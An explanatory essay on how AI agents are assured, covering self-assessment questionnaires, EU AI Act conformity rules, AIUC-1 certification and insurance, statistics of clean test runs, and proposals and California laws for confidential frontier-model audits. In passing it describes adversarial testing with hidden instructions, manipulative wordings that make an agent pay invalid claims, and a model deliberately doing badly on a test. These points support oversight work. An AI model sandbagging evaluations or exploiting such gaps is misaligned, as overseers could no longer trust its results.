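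| Provenance | Can we reconstruct how an action came about? | The returns agent has linked logs; the delivery agent has partial ones | 2 |
| Memory | Can we correct, expire and roll back what agents remember? | Nobody knows | 0 |
| Agent control | Can we limit, interrupt and audit the agent? | The returns agent has a cap and a stop switch | 2 |
| Observability | Can executives see risks, incidents and whether controls work? | Someone compiles a monthly summary by hand | 1 |

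A group of managers could do this in an afternoon and would learn mainly that nobody is responsible for the agents' memory and that the delivery agent lacks controls the returns agent has. Sure intends the exercise to find the gaps that expose the business most, and describes AGL-1 as a reference model, not an empirical benchmark. As in CAGE-1, the faulty $50 limit scores as well as a sound one would. The questions also don't require proof for a score. Elsewhere, AGL-1 lists minimum evidence for each area, including tool calls, approvals and results for agent control, and a careful user would ask for those records before scoring.

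The other questionnaire, the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Governance Readiness Assessment*, is much longer. The framework provides guidance for US financial firms that run agents on Microsoft 365, and its catalogue contains 78 controls, according to its *Framework Overview* (2026). A bank employee opens the assessment in a browser, enters the type of institution and the kinds of agent it runs, and answers yes, partial, no or not applicable for each control. Further questions refine the partial answers. A "yes" counts 1, a "partial" 0.5 and a "no" 0, and the score is the average across the applicable controls, times 100. Scores of 80 or more are green, 50 to 79 amber, and anything lower red.

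A panel beside each control shows the user where to find the setting and what evidence to expect. The person leading the exercise can send sections to the administrators who know the answers and merge their replies. Answers stay in the browser unless the user exports them, which is consistent with the argument about candour. The tool carries a disclaimer that it is not a compliance certification.

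The tool then ranks the gaps for repair:

priority = (1 − score) × regulatory weight × zone weight × phase weight.

Each of the three weights runs from 1 to 3. One rises with the number of regulations that mention the control, one with the agent's reach, and one with how soon the bank's adoption plan needs the control. For an enterprise agent in the current phase, a control that is wholly missing but appears in only one regulation scores 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. A half-finished control that appears in four regulations scores 0.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 13.5, so it ranks higher. This order is reasonable for a bank preparing for its examiners, but it may not prevent the most loss, because the formula doesn't estimate harm.

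### How much still depends on human answers

Software could in principle replace many of these answers by reading the settings directly, and the project has a separate program for this. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Assessment Engine Coverage Matrix* (May 2026 version) counts what the program can do.

| | Software can score | Left to people | Automatic check not yet built | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
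| Controls | 7 | 38 | 33 | 78 |
| Individual checks | 9 | 20 | 65 | 94 |

Counting seven controls as automated slightly overstates the automation, because a control counts once any of its checks works. All the checks work for only one of the seven, the control that restricts who may publish agents. For data retention, the program can confirm that a retention policy exists but not that the period is long enough. The 38 controls left to people include staff supervision, adversarial testing and incident analysis, which matter a good deal to whether an agent is safe in use.

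More programming would shrink the group of 33, but some of the rest may never be automatic. The project also has a 25-question assessment of readiness for more ambitious uses of AI. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *What's New* (2026) explains that software can help with six of those questions, while the other 19 are left to people by design because they concern matters such as board decisions and interviews with executives. Even on the six, the software never gives a full "yes". To check whether somebody owns the AI programme, for example, it searches staff job titles for terms like "Chief AI Officer", but it awards at most "partial" because a title doesn't prove that its holder does the work. This restraint is sensible, but it means that most of the result depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever answers.

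### Internal audit

Larger organisations already employ people to check such answers. An *internal audit* department examines other departments and normally reports to the board or its audit committee, so the manager of the refund agent doesn't control the audit's findings. Banks often describe their arrangements as three lines of defence: the business team that runs the controls, the risk and compliance staff who set rules and challenge that team, and internal audit, which checks both. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* (2026) places controls for agents within this structure.

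At the shop, the customer-service team would complete the questionnaire and internal audit would test a sample of the answers. The internal auditor could compare the approvals with the payment ledger, submit unjustified test requests without warning the team, and return a month later to check whether the fixes are finished. An outsider could do the same, but would first need access to the ledger, permission to submit the requests and a contract for the second visit.

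Internal audit is still a first-party assessment, and the auditors are only partly independent of the refund team. They don't depend on it for promotion, but both work for the same employer, and a board that has promised investors a rapid launch may not welcome bad news from either group. Small operators often have no internal audit, and an audit department with strong accounting skills may have nobody who can test a language model.

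### What European law leaves to the provider

The European Union has accepted self-assessment for most of the uses that its AI Act lists as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the relevant provision, sets out the routes:

- For uses in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III, the provider follows *internal control* and no outside body takes part. These points cover areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.
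- For biometric systems, in point 1, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a *notified body*, an outside organisation designated for the purpose, must assess the system.
- For products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, the provider follows the procedure in those laws, which may involve a notified body.

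An agent that shortlists job applicants would normally fall into the employment category, which is subject to internal control. The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is responsible for the self-assessment, so an employer that buys a ready-made recruitment agent relies on its supplier's.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and checks that its design and development process is consistent with that documentation. *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment*, a guide for companies, points out that the provider must do the underlying work and produce these records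 before the assessment begins.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's copy of Article 43 does not yet include the changes, but according to a recital in the amendment, biometric systems are still the only ones in Annex III for which outside bodies need to be designated. The amendment's reasons for the delay include late standards and the late creation of national arrangements for conformity assessment. One advantage of internal control is that providers do not have to wait for outside assessors, who do not yet exist.

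The choice is also reversible, because Article 43 allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for points 2 to 8 after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

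### Lenient grading

The main objection to self-assessment is that people tend to grade their own work leniently. On the FSI questionnaire, it takes little dishonesty to get a better rating. Suppose a bank answers yes for 50 controls, partial for 10 and no for 18. It scores 55 out of 78, or 70.5%, which is amber. If the person filling in the form decides that ten of the missing controls are not applicable, the score becomes 55 out of 68, or 80.9%, which is green, even though the bank's controls are the same. Each of the ten decisions may have seemed defensible at the time.

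Defenders of self-assessment have several replies. One is to require evidence, as CASE does by treating an undocumented control as absent. This would prevent an unsupported "yes", and a similar rule could require a written reason for every "not applicable", but the team would still choose which records to show. CASE also requires two assessors to score separately, which exposes careless and eccentric answers. However, if both report to a manager who wants a good score, they may agree because of that pressure. Internal audit handles this problem better, although internal auditors still share an employer with the team they audit.

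Outsiders can also recheck a random sample of controls, which costs far less than a full audit. If an auditor picks ten of the bank's 78 controls at random, the chance of including at least one of the ten wrongly excluded ones is about 77%. A bank that expects such a check has good reason not to inflate its score on a large scale. But if the bank has misreported only one control, the auditor has only a 13% chance of picking it, and that control could be the one that limits payments. The auditor should therefore always check the few controls whose failure could cause the largest losses and sample the rest.

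The FSI project itself has benefited from outside checking. In May 2026 its maintainers worked through the results of what they call three independent external audits of the framework and its tools, not of any bank's agents. Eight of the program's eleven automatic checks no longer matched the list of conditions they were supposed to test. The repairs raised the number of controls that software could score from one to the current seven. The maintainers rejected 13 of the 59 findings on their combined list because, they said, the auditors had read outdated material.

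## The case for certification by outside auditors

Self-assessment can help an operator manage its own agents, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging them. Suppose the shop decides to buy its refund agent from a supplier. Five suppliers send completed questionnaires, each with its own questions and scale, and all five describe their controls as strong. The shop can't tell whether a supplier tested its payment tool by attacking it or just had a salesperson fill in the form. It has no one who could test five agents, and few suppliers would let every prospective customer try to break their systems.

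Supporters of certification want an outside auditor to check each agent once against a common standard, so that many buyers can use the result. Forty retailers considering the same five agents would need 200 audits if each retailer did its own, but only five if they all trusted the same auditor.

Supporters also expect certification to reward safer suppliers. As long as buyers can't recognise a safer agent, they won't pay more for one, and a supplier that spends heavily on testing has a cost its rivals avoid. With a credible certificate, the careful supplier can charge more or win more contracts. This only works if the certificate is harder to get for an unsafe agent. If every applicant passes after enough paperwork, the certificate adds to suppliers' costs without helping buyers identify safer agents.

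Much of what is reported about buyers' difficulties comes from companies that sell a solution. *New Framework Support* (2026), an announcement by the software vendor Drata, describes outside evaluation of AI as often improvised and purchasing as slow. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the founders of one certification company said that businesses were unsure which tools to trust and who would be responsible for a failure. Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures how common the problem is.

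### How AIUC-1 works

That company is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and its standard for AI agents is AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audit and certification for agents together (Fortune, 2025).

AIUC describes the standard in detail in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The July 2026 release of the standard has 51 requirements, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. For each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and often some optional ones. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice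 AI company that holds the certificate.

The shop's five controls correspond to the standard as follows.

| The shop's control | Nearest control in AIUC-1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Rate limits and transaction caps on the agent's use of tools | Should have |
| Approval step | Human approval for sensitive tool operations | May add |
| Logs | Records of every tool call and of the agent's activity | Should have |
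| Stop switch | Ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the system | Belongs to an optional requirement |
| Named owner | An accountable lead for each kind of system change | Should have, but covers changes rather than daily conduct |

A refund agent could therefore earn the certificate without any employee approving its payments. AIUC allows this deliberately. It told the Financial Stability Board that the right controls depend on the risk, and that value limits or automated monitoring may be enough in some cases. In its worked example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, human approval only supplements tool restrictions, limits and records. That is reasonable if the agent can pay out $50 at most, but a shop that lets its agent refund $500 without approval should want to know that the certificate allows it.

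Certification goes through four stages:

1. **Scope.** The supplier and the auditor settle which product the certificate will cover and what evidence they need.
2. **Evidence and repairs.** The supplier gathers policies, technical documents and proof of its safeguards. According to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, AIUC's own team helps it find the gaps and close them. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited.
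3. **Testing.** AIUC attacks the agent with hidden instructions, attempts to extract private data, and requests that should not lead to a payment or other action. It also checks for invented answers. The supplier then repairs the weaknesses.
4. **Audit and certificate.** The auditor examines the evidence and writes a report. AIUC reviews it and issues the certificate.

Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC says it makes that decision itself, and Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says the same on its page *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. The difference matters because, on the second account, AIUC both tests the agent and declares that it has passed.

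An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. The guide also reports two AIUC estimates of how long certification takes, four to eight weeks and five to ten weeks. AIUC's requirements confirm that adversarial tests, and outside tests of tool calls, invented answers and harmful outputs, must take place at least every three months.

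The reported figure of more than 5,000 simulated attacks is one company's total. ElevenLabs says that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC's published requirements set neither a minimum number of tests nor a pass mark, so a buyer can't assume that every certificate rests on the same amount of testing. Limebear doesn't report how many of the 5,835 tests the agents failed. A buyer therefore needs the full audit report, which should contain the test results.

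### What a clean test proves

Imagine that an agent passes 5,000 tests without a single failure. If it fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of a clean run of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 5,000 tests, p is about 0.0006, or 0.06%. A perfect result is therefore consistent with up to 12 failures among the shop's 20,000 monthly refund decisions, if those decisions are similar to the test cases. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that.

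A clean run is still informative, because an agent that failed one case in a thousand would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. An employee who tries twenty claims and finds nothing wrong can rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Specialised outsiders can do large-scale testing much better than most operators can.

The bound is weaker for any single kind of failure. If ElevenLabs's 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category would have about 417, and 417 tests with no failures bound the failure rate at about 0.7%. A shop that worries mainly about wrong payments should check how many tests tried to cause one. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

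The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet. Tests can easily fail to be independent. If a tester writes 50 basic scenarios and rewords each one a hundred times, the suite has 5,000 tests, but an agent that handles one wording will often handle the other ninety-nine. If the wording never changes the result, the suite has only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 6%.

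Repairs cause a similar problem. Sensiba and Fin both describe a process in which testing exposes weaknesses and the supplier fixes them before certification. If the tester then reruns the same cases, a pass shows that the repairs work on those cases. The tester needs new cases to estimate how the repaired agent will handle others.

The second assumption fails for attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 persuades the agent to pay an invalid claim. A suite of 5,000 randomly chosen wordings has about a 61% chance of missing it. A customer who finds the wording, or reads it on a forum, can use it every time, so the failure rate for that customer is close to 100%, even though the rate among randomly chosen wordings is still 0.01%.

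Faults in new situations are even harder to rule out. If the suite contains no claims split into several payments, it hasn't tested for the split-refund fault, and a clean result puts no limit on how often that fault occurs. The same is true of new faults that could arise if the shop later lets the agent issue vouchers, or if the supplier changes the model between two rounds of tests.

AIUC's tests may also overstate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, because they include deliberate attacks, while most customers have simple requests, such as a refund for a broken kettle. To claim a failure rate for ordinary use, a supplier needs to test a separate sample of ordinary requests and report those results separately from the attack results.

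### Certificates for the agent and for the company

The supplier may also send the shop other documents, such as a certificate under *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard for AI management systems. According to *Maintaining Compliance*, an online course from startiso.pages.dev, the certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. The supplier could hold it even if nobody outside the company had ever tested its refund agent by asking for a refund.

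A companion standard, *ISO/IEC 42006*, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. National accreditation bodies can then check the certifiers. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the certification company BSI lists accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work. BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, but AIUC itself accredits the auditors for that standard. Certifiers therefore have stronger outside supervision under the ISO system, although AIUC-1 provides more direct evidence about the agent.

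A *SOC 2* report covers the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data, under rules set by the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA. In the more demanding version, Type II, an auditor reports on whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to twelve months according to Fini, another agent vendor. This gives direct evidence of whether the controls work in practice, which the management-system certificate gives only indirectly. But the controls concern data and infrastructure. An auditor might confirm that former employees lost their access to customer records without examining how the agent reacts when a customer lies to it.

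| Document from the supplier | What the shop can learn | What the shop still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate and full report | Which agent product AIUC tested, which safeguards it has, and how it performed when testers tried to misuse its tools | Whether the shop's own payment limits, permissions and staff reviews work |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the supplier has an organised way to assess AI risks, assign responsibility and correct problems | Whether this refund agent pays invalid claims |
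| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the supplier's data-protection controls worked over the period | Whether the agent follows the returns policy or resists manipulation |

None of the three would necessarily reveal that the shop had applied its $50 approval limit to each payment instead of each order. If the supplier delivered the agent with that fault, AIUC's testers could have caught it, provided they tried a split claim. If the shop introduced the fault when it set up the agent, the supplier's certificate doesn't cover it.

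AIUC agreed in its submission that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured, and it recommended a separate check of each important use. It would allow a bank's own staff to do that check if they are independent and skilled enough. It sees outside assessment as most useful where the operator lacks expertise, independence or access to the supplier's evidence, or where the agent has a lot of authority.

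An operator can also certify its own version of a supplier's agent. ElevenLabs says that customers who build on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. One of them, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it, certified a voice agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. This makes certification practical for smaller companies. But the reused evidence can't cover what the customer added, so the remaining requirements deserve the closest examination. For the shop, these would probably include the payment limits.

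In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, he points out, so the supplier has a lot of freedom to choose what to certify. A supplier with one well-protected agent and four weak ones can have only the first certified and put the badge on its website. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

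### A validation of working agents

An outside firm can examine an agent without issuing a certificate. Bretton AI, for example, has announced that the accounting and advisory firm Kaufman Rossin validated its agents, which help financial companies verify customers' identities, look for money laundering and check names against sanctions lists. Banks commonly use this kind of review, called *model validation*, for the models behind their risk and compliance decisions.

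The Paypers, a news site about payments, reported that the review covered the agents' accuracy and stability, how well a person can trace their decisions, and how Bretton manages changes and monitors the agents in use. Kaufman Rossin also compared Bretton's approach with industry practice and regulatory guidance. A principal at Kaufman Rossin praised Bretton for combining a language model with fixed rules and requiring human review before any final decision.

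That list of subjects is sensible, and it includes the agents' outputs as well as the company's paperwork. But the report in The Paypers contains no error rate, sample size or description of faults. A bank would want to know how many sanctioned names the agents missed, out of how many, and how many innocent customers they flagged. It would also need the results before and after human review, since a good reviewer can correct a poor agent's mistakes before they reach the final results, while a hurried one can approve them.

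The public account therefore shows that an outside firm examined the agents' accuracy, but not how accurate they are. A bank considering a contract can ask Bretton for the full report, but other readers have only a favourable announcement. A supplier whose agents did badly would have little reason to publicise the result, so published validations are very weak evidence of how often agents pass.

### Insurance, and who bears the losses

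AIUC's most distinctive idea is to tie insurance to the audit. It offers liability coverage to agent suppliers and their customers. Reinsurance News quotes the company as saying that price and availability depend directly on audit results, with better terms for safer systems. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that large partner insurers provide the policies to companies that meet the standard.

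An insurer would want the audit so that it can price safer and riskier agents differently. Suppose half of all refund agents cause insured losses averaging $10,000 a year each, and the other half $50,000. An insurer that can't distinguish them has to charge at least $30,000 per agent to break even. The safer suppliers then pay $20,000 too much and may decide to go without insurance. If they do, the insurer has to raise its price to $50,000 to cover the riskier agents that remain. An audit that separates the two groups lets the insurer offer the safer ones a price near $10,000. A safer supplier then saves up to $20,000 a year, which can pay for the audit and some of the repairs.

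The reward works only as well as the audit predicts losses, and it covers only harm that leads to a claim. An agent that wrongly refuses small refunds to thousands of customers may never cost the insurer anything, because few people sue over $30. An insured supplier may also take less care, because the insurer pays for failures. Insurers usually counter this by making the supplier pay part of each loss.

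Critics think AIUC has too many roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC earns more if more agents qualify, and the supplier chooses the auditor, who would like to be hired again. AIUC also has a conflict when it helps with repairs, because its testers later examine an agent that their colleagues helped prepare.

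AIUC's founders reply, in Zeltser's account, that losses on certified agents would hit the company directly. If so, AIUC has a good reason to be strict, and a stronger one than the rating agencies had, since they didn't insure the bonds they rated. But the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If a partner insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns a fixed commission on each policy, a lax certificate brings AIUC income now and mainly risks its reputation later. A commission that shrinks as claims rise would restore part of the incentive, and a share in the losses would restore more.

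AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that buyers should be free to use an equivalent method. It also warns that dependence on a few assurance providers can give many companies the same false confidence at once. That risk applies to AIUC-1 too. If forty retailers rely on one examiner whose tests omit split claims, the same fault may go undetected at all forty.

Outsiders could judge the founders' reply much better if AIUC published its share of the losses and the claims record of the agents it has certified, grouped by test results. If agents with better results produced no fewer claims, insurers would have little reason to offer them better terms.

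## The case for audits with confidential access and public rules

A certifier can attack a finished agent and read its supplier's documents, but it learns little about the underlying model because the model's developer keeps most of the relevant facts confidential. Brundage and colleagues think a model's safety depends largely on those facts. They want outside auditors to examine developers' unreleased systems, internal records and decisions under strict secrecy, with public rules governing the auditors. Three state laws passed in 2026 adopt parts of this proposal, though none would require the shop to have its refund agent audited.

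### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refused nearly every request for help with a cyberattack. An outsider can try similar requests on the public product, but can't tell which version the developer tested, whether the developer left out worse results, or whether its staff use a more capable version without the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become even less adequate. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. They already withhold some details of their safety work because criminals could use those details to get around safeguards. Systems made of several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final output, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

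Publishing everything would help attackers as well as critics. The proposed solution resembles a financial audit, in which an auditor reads a company's confidential records and gives the public a conclusion. Outsiders can't see the evidence and have to trust the auditor, so much of the proposal covers who may conduct audits and how thorough they must be.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of access helps. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Nobody knows how many of those problems the developers would have found themselves. Some of the paper's many co-authors also work for organisations that stand to gain from more auditing, including AIUC and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

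### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the well-guarded flagship product and misses an internal tool with wider permissions.
- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same, but the developer relaxes a filter, adds a tool or routes some users to a different model, so the tested system is no longer the one in use.
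- **Unsafe assembly of safe parts.** A model refuses a harmful request in a chat but contributes to the same harm when software splits the task into many innocent-looking steps.
- **Boundary mismatch.** The public product is secure, but the developer stores the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, on poorly protected machines. A thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

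The split refund at the shop resembles the third of these, because each $40 payment is acceptable but the total is not. A developer's auditor faces the same problem across dozens of systems, many of which the public doesn't know about.

For this reason Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to judge the company as a whole, including its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware is included because large training runs consume a lot of computing power. If the developer's records account for only 70% of what its machines did, the auditor can ask about the other 30%. An auditor can use the shop's payment ledger in the same way. Accounting for computing power is much harder than adding up refunds, however, and in the less demanding kinds of audit the auditor would have to trust the developer's figures.

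### Access without leaks

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who sees this material. Leaked weights can't be recalled, and an auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another.

Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their safeguards from other fields. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops. Companies considering a merger sometimes let a small *clean team* read sensitive files but keep it out of decisions that the information could bias, and an audit firm could divide its staff the same way. For technical tests, a secure computing environment can let the auditor probe a model without being able to copy it. It should also prevent the developer from seeing the test questions, because the developer could train the next model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such an arrangement with software from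 OpenMined, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

A developer could also cite secrecy whenever a request is inconvenient. The proposal therefore includes quick mediation of disputes and a rule from financial auditing: if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Without this rule, a developer with something to hide would do better to refuse access than to grant it.

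### The four AI Assurance Levels

Some audits need to go deeper than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high level does not mean that a developer is safe, because an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Estimated cost |
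|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, an organisation chart, a few internal documents and interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the internals, samples of training and test logs | Decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
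| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view of every model, with continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Several audit teams, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to them.

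**AAL-1** corresponds to best current practice. A small team spends a few weeks testing one system for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and reads some documents about how the developer decided to release it. The team might report that it found no sign the model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The team would notice glaring gaps between policy and documentation, but would largely take the company's statements at face value. In some other industries, this review wouldn't be thorough enough to count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

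At **AAL-2**, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and check that the model they were given is the one customers use. They also read the developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and verify most or all of it. They interview staff to help compare the written release procedure with what people actually did.

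An AAL-2 audit can uncover negligence and selective reporting, but it depends on sampling. Suppose a developer ran 40 internal tests and described two of them too favourably. Auditors who repeat eight at random have about a 36% chance of picking at least one of the two. As with the bank's controls, the sample should always include the most important tests. Even so, the auditors assume that the parts they didn't examine resemble the parts they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

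Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. As an illustration, they suggest that this group include any company that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if developers invested in protecting trade secrets and auditors invested in common methods.

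Under **AAL-3**, auditors can examine everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude it, which reverses the usual presumption about scope. They also follow major decisions as the company makes them. Several accredited firms take part over several years, and someone other than the developer must pay them. The auditors should be able to detect most concealment, including large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. A determined sceptic would still have doubts, because a company could compromise the monitoring equipment or collude with others.

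AAL-4 is for readers who assume the developer will cheat if it can. Auditors verify the hardware, take samples apart to look for tampering, arrive unannounced, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying arms treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check an agreement on AI safety. Very ingenious new forms of evasion could still succeed.

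Nobody can buy an audit at either of the top two levels yet. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. For now, the practical choice is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Moving up to AAL-2 may double or triple the price, and the main benefit is that the audit relies less on the developer's word. That seems worth paying for at a company whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' agents.

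### What developers want from outside assessors

Developers broadly accept outside assessment but want to keep more control over it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers practices among the industry body's member companies. It says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, and it describes three possible roles for outside assessors.

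The first job is *confirmation*, in which the assessor checks work the developer has already done. This may mean running the developer's tests again, asking whether they measure the right thing, or checking the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. For example, if a developer concluded that a model can't help build a biological weapon because it failed a test of laboratory knowledge, a reviewer would ask whether the test covered the steps that stop people from building one. The second job is *robustness*, in which outsiders choose their own methods and may try to break the safeguards. The third is *supplementation*, in which outsiders provide skills or staff the developer lacks, for example in classified subjects.

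The Forum's members concede that repeating a test often reveals problems, such as programming errors, biased scoring, and models that behave quite differently after a small change of wording. They also rightly point out that few outside organisations can do this work well, that the field has no common technical standards, and that two assessors may design their studies so differently that nobody can compare the results. Requiring hundreds of deep audits next year would probably produce many shallow ones.

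The main disagreement is about who decides what the assessor examines. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, based on how informative they expect the work to be. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and to widen the scope when something looks wrong. They point out that developers can currently influence the timing and scope of assessments that use confidential information, and whether those assessments are published.

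The shortage of assessors is a reason to do fewer audits or start with the riskiest systems, but not to let developers choose what gets audited. If a developer hires an assessor to confirm one set of biological tests, the assessor may do that perfectly and never learn that an internal coding agent has access to the whole network. Internal teams know their systems better than outside auditors do, so auditors should use their work, but auditors must also be free to ask about things that aren't on the developer's list.

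### Who should license the auditors

A developer that volunteers for audits can also stop volunteering. If only careful companies take part, they bear a cost that their competitors avoid, and the public remains exposed to the least careful companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation, encouraged by government purchasing rules and insurance. They also want a supervisor for the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The supervisor would need the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

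Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already proposed a more ambitious division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will lead regulators to improve their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But regulators could also compete by being lenient, so the scheme works only if the government measures the outcomes and revokes the licences of regulators that fail to achieve them.

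An organisation called Fathom sponsored a similar Californian bill, SB 813, which changed a great deal before it became law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive drafts. Under an early draft, the state's Attorney General would have licensed private bodies for three years at a time. Each applicant would have had to present a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats acceptably low, and the Attorney General would have set minimum requirements for these plans. A licensed body would then have certified models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that no longer met its requirements.

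In return, a certified developer would have gained a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care. If somebody sued over an injury or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful unless the person suing produced evidence to overturn that presumption. This would have given developers a strong reason to join, but if a certifier was careless, people harmed by a system it had approved would have had a harder case to win.

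A later draft created a state commission to write the standards itself. The commission would have written two, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has neither the commission nor the presumption.

### What the new state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and have procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or lose their independence. An organisation may charge market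 rates to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The law states explicitly that nobody needs such an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The remaining reward for having one is modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive. This provision covers the use of AI as well as its development, so the shop could offer such an audit as evidence that it had taken care, but a judge or jury could still find that the audit did not examine what mattered in the case.

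A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may offer or conduct a *covered AI audit*, which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The final definition is broader than earlier drafts, which applied only where a statute required an independent audit. It would probably still exclude an AIUC-1 certificate that a supplier obtains purely to impress customers.

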